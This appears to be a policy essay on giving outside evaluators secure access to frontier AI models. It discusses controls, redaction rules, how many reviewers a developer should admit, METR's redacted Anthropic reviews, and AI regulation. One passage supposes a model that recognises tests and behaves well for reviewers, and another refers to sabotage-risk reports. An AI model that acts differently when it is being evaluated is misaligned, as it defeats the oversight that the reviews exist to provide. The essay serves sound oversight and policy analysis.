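- An account outlives the contract. Comparing the list of active accounts with the list of current contracts reveals this at once. Any login after the end date is an incident, even if it turns out to be an honest reviewer fetching a chart.
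- Findings arrive by ordinary e-mail. The message leaves copies in two mail systems, their backups and every phone that synchronises with them, and the sender can't delete them all. This usually means that the secure channel is too awkward to use, so a reprimand without a better channel won't stop it.
- A reviewer can't say where its transcripts are. If it takes days to answer, the reviewer couldn't have carried out a duty to destroy them either, and couldn't tell the developer what a thief had taken.

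The last of these need not involve secrets from inside a model. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that a contractor had left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models. Hurel and colleagues give this as an example of access persistence, but it fits accidental exposure better, because the folder was open by mistake rather than through a permission that was no longer needed. There was no evidence of malicious use.

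### How controls can damage the review

A developer that logs every prompt can see what the reviewers suspect. If they spend three days asking about one family of toxins, the company can add a filter for it, train the model against those questions or prepare staff for the interview. This doesn't require bad faith, since an engineer who hears about a weakness naturally wants to fix it. The reviewers' report then describes a model that is safer on the questions they asked than on others. Of the controls in the table, reviewing query patterns poses this problem most directly, because the developer does it alone.

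One remedy is to divide the log. The developer's security staff see the times, volumes, machines and model versions, which is enough to notice a stolen credential or a mass download. The text stays encrypted on the developer's servers, and a third party, such as an audit firm, holds the key. If the security staff raise an alarm, the third party opens the relevant session and tells the reviewer. The log may also protect the reviewer by showing that a leak came from somewhere else. But unless the model runs in an enclave, the developer's servers handle the prompts in plain text, so the developer's engineers could read them without touching the log. The third party would have to check the records of who had access to those servers.

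Reviewers can also test whether the developer has acted on what it saw. Before the review starts, they write 400 prompts, split them at random into two halves and deposit the list with the third party. They run the first half in week one. In week four they run both halves. Suppose the model refuses 60% of each half when nobody has interfered. With 200 prompts in each half, the difference between the two refusal rates has a standard error of

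$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{200}} \approx 4.9 \text{ percentage points.}$$

A gap of more than about ten points in week four would be strong evidence that somebody had changed the model in response to the first half. A smaller gap would not rule out interference. The method also fails if the developer's fix works on prompts the developer hasn't seen, but such a fix is a real improvement.

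The ban on logging outputs for distillation can interfere with the review, because a reviewer needs to save thousands of transcripts, just as someone planning to train a copy of the model would. The clause should prohibit training on the outputs but allow reviewers to collect them.

Approval steps damage a review by using up its time. Suppose the reviewers have 20 working days, setting up accounts takes three and closing them takes two. If the team makes four requests for further access and each stops the work for two days, the time left for testing is

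$$20 - 3 - 2 - (4 \times 2) = 7 \text{ days.}$$

That is about a third of what the agreement promised, and evaluators already struggle to build new tests in three weeks. The developer can set up access before the first day of the review and close it after the last. It can also approve foreseeable requests in advance, answer the rest within one working day, and extend the review by a day for every day it is late, so that it gains nothing by being slow.

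Publication clauses can let a developer suppress findings altogether. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its August risk report. It redacted nothing, but if another developer used such a right, readers might never find out. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum letter want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to be free to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. Full control is hard to reconcile with a developer's legitimate interest in keeping a working jailbreak out of a published review. A narrower rule that serves both sides would let the developer request redactions only in listed categories, such as hazardous instructions, unfixed weaknesses and trade secrets, and only within ten working days. After that, the reviewer could publish, state how many passages the developer removed and say whether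 the removals changed the conclusions. An independent person would settle disputes over redactions.

The duty to report dangerous abilities within hours also means that the developer may fix a fault before anyone else knows of it. This is good for safety, but the report should still give the model version and the dates of the finding and the fix, so that readers learn what the company had missed. Reviewers also need the legal protection that Hurel and colleagues pair with this duty. Without it, a tester who finds something alarming must either breach the contract by keeping quiet or risk a lawsuit over how they found it.

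None of these remedies helps if the developer ignores the result. Apollo Research says embedded evaluations could fail if access is poor, resources are too few, or findings "carry little weight in actual decisions."

### A four-week review by five people

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't carry out a serious cyberattack even with its safeguards off, and hires a small reviewer to check. In the reviewer's team of five, only the two testers have accounts on the unsafeguarded model, which they use for testing. An engineer runs the test machines, an analyst reads transcripts but can't send prompts, and a team leader reads documents and interviews staff. The engineer could still steal a tester's token from the test machines, so a colleague approves any change the engineer makes to those machines during the review. The days in the schedule are working days.

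| When | Work | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 6 days before | The developer assesses the reviewer's security and vets the five people and a substitute. Both sides sign the reporting times, end date and publication terms. | The reviewer supplies a map of every place that will hold transcripts. |
| 5 to 1 days before | The engineer builds the test machines and rehearses on a public model. The leader deposits the sealed list of prompts. | The team triggers the emergency stop and tries to reach a blocked website from inside a test machine. |
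| Days 1–2 | The testers receive their hardware keys, confirm the model version and run the first half of the prompts. | The developer matches every account to a name. |
| Days 3–10 | The team runs the main attack exercises, with someone on call for the live monitor. The leader interviews staff. | Both sides compare active accounts with the agreed list on days 5 and 10. |
| Days 11–15 | The testers repeat failed exercises and fine-tune a separate copy if the model came close to succeeding. | The developer answers each request for more access within a day. |
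| Days 16–20 | The testers run both halves of the prompts and finish the remaining exercises. All accounts expire at 6 p.m. on day 20. | The analyst compares the refusal rates of the two halves. |
| Day 21 | The developer deletes the fine-tuned copy. | Someone outside the project tries every old login and key. |
| Days 25–35 | The developer reads the draft and asks for any redactions. | The reviewer counts them for the published report. |
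| Day 45 | The reviewer destroys its working copies. One encrypted set stays with the developer for a year. | The reviewer signs off each place on the map. |

The team gets its full 20 days with the model, but access takes three weeks to prepare, and the case stays open for five weeks afterwards. Much of that work can be reused if the same reviewer comes back for the next model.

Suppose a thief takes a tester's laptop on a train on day 8. The tester phones the developer within the hour, and the developer revokes the tester's account. A token left on the laptop would have expired that evening in any case, and the transcripts are on the project's storage, not on the laptop. The other tester keeps working, and the substitute starts the next morning with a new key. If the two testers had shared an account, the developer would have had to lock out both.

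## Weighing the remaining exposure against the verification gain

Careful controls make a loss through reviewers less likely but never rule it out, so a company that waits for zero risk will never admit anyone. It makes sense to admit another reviewer as long as the harm their findings are expected to prevent exceeds the expected loss their access adds.

### How many reviewers to admit

Let $p$ be the probability that a concealed danger exists, $f$ the probability that one reviewer finds it if it does, and $H$ the harm it would cause. Let $a$ be the exposure that each reviewer adds and $L$ the damage from a loss. Suppose for now that reviewers succeed or fail independently, and that the company fixes whatever they find. The $n$-th reviewer then helps only if the previous $n-1$ all missed the danger, so that reviewer is worth admitting if

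$$p f (1-f)^{n-1} H > aL.$$

In an illustrative example, a concealed danger exists with probability 5%, each reviewer finds it with probability 40%, and each reviewer adds a 0.1% chance of a loss. The 0.1% is the same figure assumed earlier for weight theft through reviewers who work on the developer's servers. The table shows the expected harm that each reviewer averts, as a percentage of $H$.

| Reviewer | If reviewers miss things independently | If reviewers share a blind spot |
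|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 2nd | 1.20% | 0.40% |
| 3rd | 0.72% | 0.08% |
| 4th | 0.43% | 0.02% |
| 5th | 0.26% | under 0.01% |
| 6th | 0.16% | under 0.01% |
| 7th | 0.09% | under 0.01% |

If the loss is as bad as the danger, each reviewer adds an expected loss of 0.1% of $H$. With independent reviewers, the sixth averts 0.16% of $H$ and the seventh 0.09%, so the company should admit six. If the loss is ten times as bad, each reviewer adds an expected loss of 1% of $H$, and the company should stop at two. The right ratio of loss to danger depends on what could leak. Leaking a list of weaknesses that the company has already repaired would do little harm, but theft of the weights could do more harm than the danger under review.

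Nobody has measured any of these inputs, and the answer is sensitive to them. If the company acts on only half of what reviewers find, it should stop at five reviewers when the loss is as bad as the danger. When the loss is ten times as bad, even the first reviewer's benefit only equals the added risk. Better controls increase the number of reviewers worth admitting. With a loss ten times as bad, cutting the added exposure from 0.1% to 0.01% raises that number from two to six. Spending on controls is therefore often a better response to the risk than turning reviewers away.

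The formula also helps outsiders judge a refusal. A company that accepts the example's probabilities but refuses even the first reviewer must believe that a loss would be more than 20 times as bad as the danger. If it doesn't believe that, it must think that the danger is less likely, the reviewer less able or the exposure larger than the example assumes, and outsiders can ask which of these it believes.

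The weakest assumption is that each reviewer has an independent 40% chance of finding a danger. Reviewers come from a small field and use similar tests. If their shared methods always miss half of the possible dangers, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding a danger in the other half, one reviewer still finds 40% of dangers overall. A second reviewer, however, would mostly find the same dangers as the first. The right-hand column shows that the company should then stop at two reviewers if the loss is as bad as the danger, and at one if it is ten times as bad.

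A model that recognises tests could create a blind spot like this, since it might behave well for everyone who sees only its answers. The remedy is to add a reviewer who works differently, for example by examining activations, which can reveal test awareness that the model never mentions. After two ordinary reviewers, such a reviewer averts 0.5% of $H$ even if they find only 20% of the dangers in the blind half. That is about six times as much as a third ordinary reviewer would avert.

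Reviewers also differ in skill and in how well they protect what they see. Suppose a small organisation finds a danger only 10% of the time and adds 0.5% exposure because its servers are poorly protected. If losing the material would do as much harm as the danger, the organisation would only break even as the sole reviewer. After a first reviewer with the usual 40% chance of finding the danger, it would avert 0.3% of $H$ but add an expected loss of 0.5%, so the company should turn it down. If the company lends it secure laptops and storage that reduce the exposure to 0.1%, the organisation is worth admitting.

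Exposure may also grow more slowly than the number of reviewers, because a spy who targets the weakest reviewer gains little from a sixth who is as careful as the other five.

### The same dilemma in arms control

Governments have long faced a version of this problem in arms control. Rival states could often save money by agreeing not to arm against each other, but they seldom do. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to monitoring. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but what they reveal can also show a rival how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power competition before the Second World War, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

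Iraq's suspicion of inspectors had some basis. American newspapers reported in early 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspection mission to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

In general terms, let $m$ be the least openness that would reassure the other side and $x$ the most that the inspected side can safely allow. An agreement is possible only if

$$m \le x.$$

If $m$ is larger than $x$, both sides may be sincere and still fail to agree. Hosted models and enclaves help by raising $x$, since they let an inspector learn the answer to a question without taking away the material behind it.

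The parallel is closest when rivals have to check each other. If two AI companies promised to slow their training, each would want proof that the other had done so. That proof would include records of computing power and training runs, which are also what a competitor most wants to see. A treaty between governments on AI development would raise the same difficulty, with intelligence services on both sides.

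The conflict between verification and secrecy is weaker for a review like METR's than for arms control, because the inspector is not a rival. METR trains no competing model, so it can look at everything and tell others only its conclusion. A secret reaches a competitor only if METR loses it or someone steals it. A government can also compel a company to accept inspection, which nobody can easily do to a great power. And the people at risk from a company's hidden danger are mostly members of the public, who have no secrets of their own to offer in exchange for reassurance.

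However, a neutral inspector solves only part of the problem, because members of the public may want to see the evidence themselves, and anything published for them also reaches the company's rivals.

### What METR saw and what its readers got

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the access Anthropic gave METR for a study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic shared its unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal data on training, and made researchers available to explain the figures. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but the access still exceeded METR's expectations. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also examined staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

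Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. In the main analysis, scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

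Readers cannot see much of the evidence behind METR's judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to take out confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even this was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what they covered.

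The access still improved verification. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

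The gain for everyone else was smaller. Brinsa reports METR's complaint that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". This reliance matters because much of the hidden evidence, METR wrote, had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous. Under the rule above, a second team with the same access would have been worth a good deal, because it might well have interpreted the evidence differently.

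Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. This may be METR's most important conclusion for policy, but outsiders cannot check it.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is still serious. METR saw metrics on each stage of training and the computing power each used. A rival with those figures would learn which investments had worked without repeating the experiments. Faster rivals would hurt Anthropic's business, but anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast should also count them as a harm to the public. Mowshowitz, who does think so, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

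Earlier reviews led to less conflict. In March 2026 Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redactions in the public version, and METR judged that disclosing those passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and little benefit to the public. This check is useful because METR had read the redacted text. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic left unredacted, was relatively lightweight and drew only on the company's internal risk report. Three cases are few, but it makes sense that a reviewer who learns more also learns more that the company wants to keep private.

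Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that publishing only the verdict is a poor basis for safety standards because the science of losing control of AI is still immature. Companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, a few weeks before the assessment appeared.

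An investor can accept an auditor's short opinion on a company's accounts because the profession has agreed rules for reaching it. AI evaluators have no such rules yet, and other experts can't help develop them without seeing the evidence. Cotra's argument is strong for questions that depend mostly on interpretation, such as the pace of research, but weaker for claims that a reviewer can test and report a number for, such as "this filter blocks these requests".

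### When security is a good reason and when it is an excuse

The Frontier Model Forum sets out the developers' general position. It wants assessors to get only the information they need, and to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. It also wants companies to protect intellectual property such as training data and weights. The Forum warns that detailed documents about safeguards could help someone defeat them, and that outsiders may be unable to reproduce some tests because the techniques involve a company's secrets.

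Most of this is ordinary security practice, and the losses described earlier support it. But "minimum" has no fixed meaning when the company decides what is necessary. Practice has already moved beyond some of the Forum's examples. The Forum lists training data as something to protect, yet Apollo Research reviewers embedded at OpenAI now see some of it.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic also announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything because some information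 would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them report evidence and reasoned conclusions.

Critics reply that a company can use security to shield itself from scrutiny, because it decides what counts as sensitive and can apply that label to embarrassing material as well as dangerous material. In the clearest recent dispute, Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic on 27 November for METR's unredacted report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

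Byrne (2026) answered the same day and asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. He acknowledged the commercial case against publishing it but argued that this does not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that frontier companies put competition ahead of public safety.

One way to check whether security is a company's real reason for refusing a reviewer is to ask whether it gives contractors and customers comparable access. The comparison covers who outside the company already has the material, how many of them there are, how the company vetted them and what controls they work under. If a data vendor or paying customer can see something under looser conditions than a reviewer would accept, security alone can't explain refusing the reviewer.

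Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so it would be hard to argue that giving a well-protected reviewer an ordinary account on the same model posed an unacceptable risk. Companies also open confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers, so a flat refusal to show a safety auditor any internal documents would be unjustified. Anthropic's reluctance to publish detailed training metrics is believable, however, because few outsiders are likely to receive them.

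The test has limits. Earlier access may have been a mistake, as with the missing biology filters for Anthropic's 50,000 vendor workers, and a company that has just closed such a gap should not have to reopen it for reviewers. Reviewers may also publish what they learn or work for several rival laboratories in the same year, which contractors usually don't do. A company benefits from a contractor's access, so it may accept a risk for a contractor that it would not take for a reviewer. Refusing the reviewer then shows how much the company values the review, but not that it lied about the risk. A company can also pass the test by keeping an embarrassing document from everybody.

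METR is the closest comparison in the parliamentary dispute, because it is an outside organisation that has already seen the evidence in confidence. The question is whether a committee could protect that evidence as well. A committee of politicians and their staff may be less secure than METR, and Anthropic could reasonably say so, or offer to let members read the report in a room at its London office. In the letter, White mentions neither and relies on the sensitivity of the information, which is a good reason not to publish the report but only a partial reason to refuse a confidential reading.

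### Who pays for a wrong decision

A company that loses its training methods bears most of the damage itself, through lost sales and a smaller lead. If thieves take the weights, the company loses its lead and the public faces whatever the thieves do with an unprotected model. If no review happens and a danger goes unnoticed, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. The company might face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but its losses would probably be smaller than the harm from a major attack or a loss of control.

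An honest company that gets every probability right can still admit too few reviewers if it would bear all of the loss but only a tenth of the danger. In the example where the loss is as bad as the danger, six independent reviewers are worth admitting from society's point of view. The company would stop at two, because the loss is ten times as bad for it as its share of the danger.

Other parties also have skewed incentives. A politician who demands full disclosure loses nothing when a company's secrets reach a rival, so a legislature may ask for too much. Reviewers gain work and influence from being admitted, and after a leak they mainly lose reputation and future clients, which may be much less than the developer loses. Neither the developer nor the reviewer is therefore a neutral judge of how much access is right, and rules on access partly determine which of them decides.

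### How the rules divide the choice

European rules let the company choose first, but a regulator can overrule it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

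The AI Act goes further than the code. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. A company in Europe can decline a particular reviewer but may therefore be unable to refuse them all.

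California's SB 53 leaves more of the decision to the company. Large developers do not have to give outside evaluators access, but they must explain in a published framework how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators took part before a release.

The law lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This resembles the arrangement METR negotiated, in which readers can't see the evidence but are told that something has been left out.

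*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify what they claim. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The verification side is less developed so far, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. An obvious place to begin is requiring companies to admit outside reviewers, which they do not currently have to do.

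The federal position is much harder to describe because the government has kept secret the framework that followed President Trump's June 2026 executive order. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the administration had still not released the framework. Outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

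A ban on such sharing could stop the UK AI Security Institute from testing American models before release, and the field would lose one of its most experienced reviewers. Keeping the framework secret may protect some security details, but a reviewer who is told "the framework doesn't allow it" cannot check whether that is true.

The SAFE AI Act would move the choice furthest from the companies. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer. On 4 December the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators could work under security clearances and counter-intelligence protection that a small non-profit can't afford. But they would also concentrate several companies' secrets in one agency, whose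 officials could pass them to other parts of government, so the bill would need strict limits on who may see those secrets.

The draft would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. A developer that pays for more of the harm has more to gain from finding dangers early. In the example, if liability raised the company's share of the harm from a tenth to a half, the number of reviewers it would want to admit would rise from two to five. This incentive would not extend to cases where someone deliberately uses the model to make a weapon, unless the final text counted that as an unintended action.
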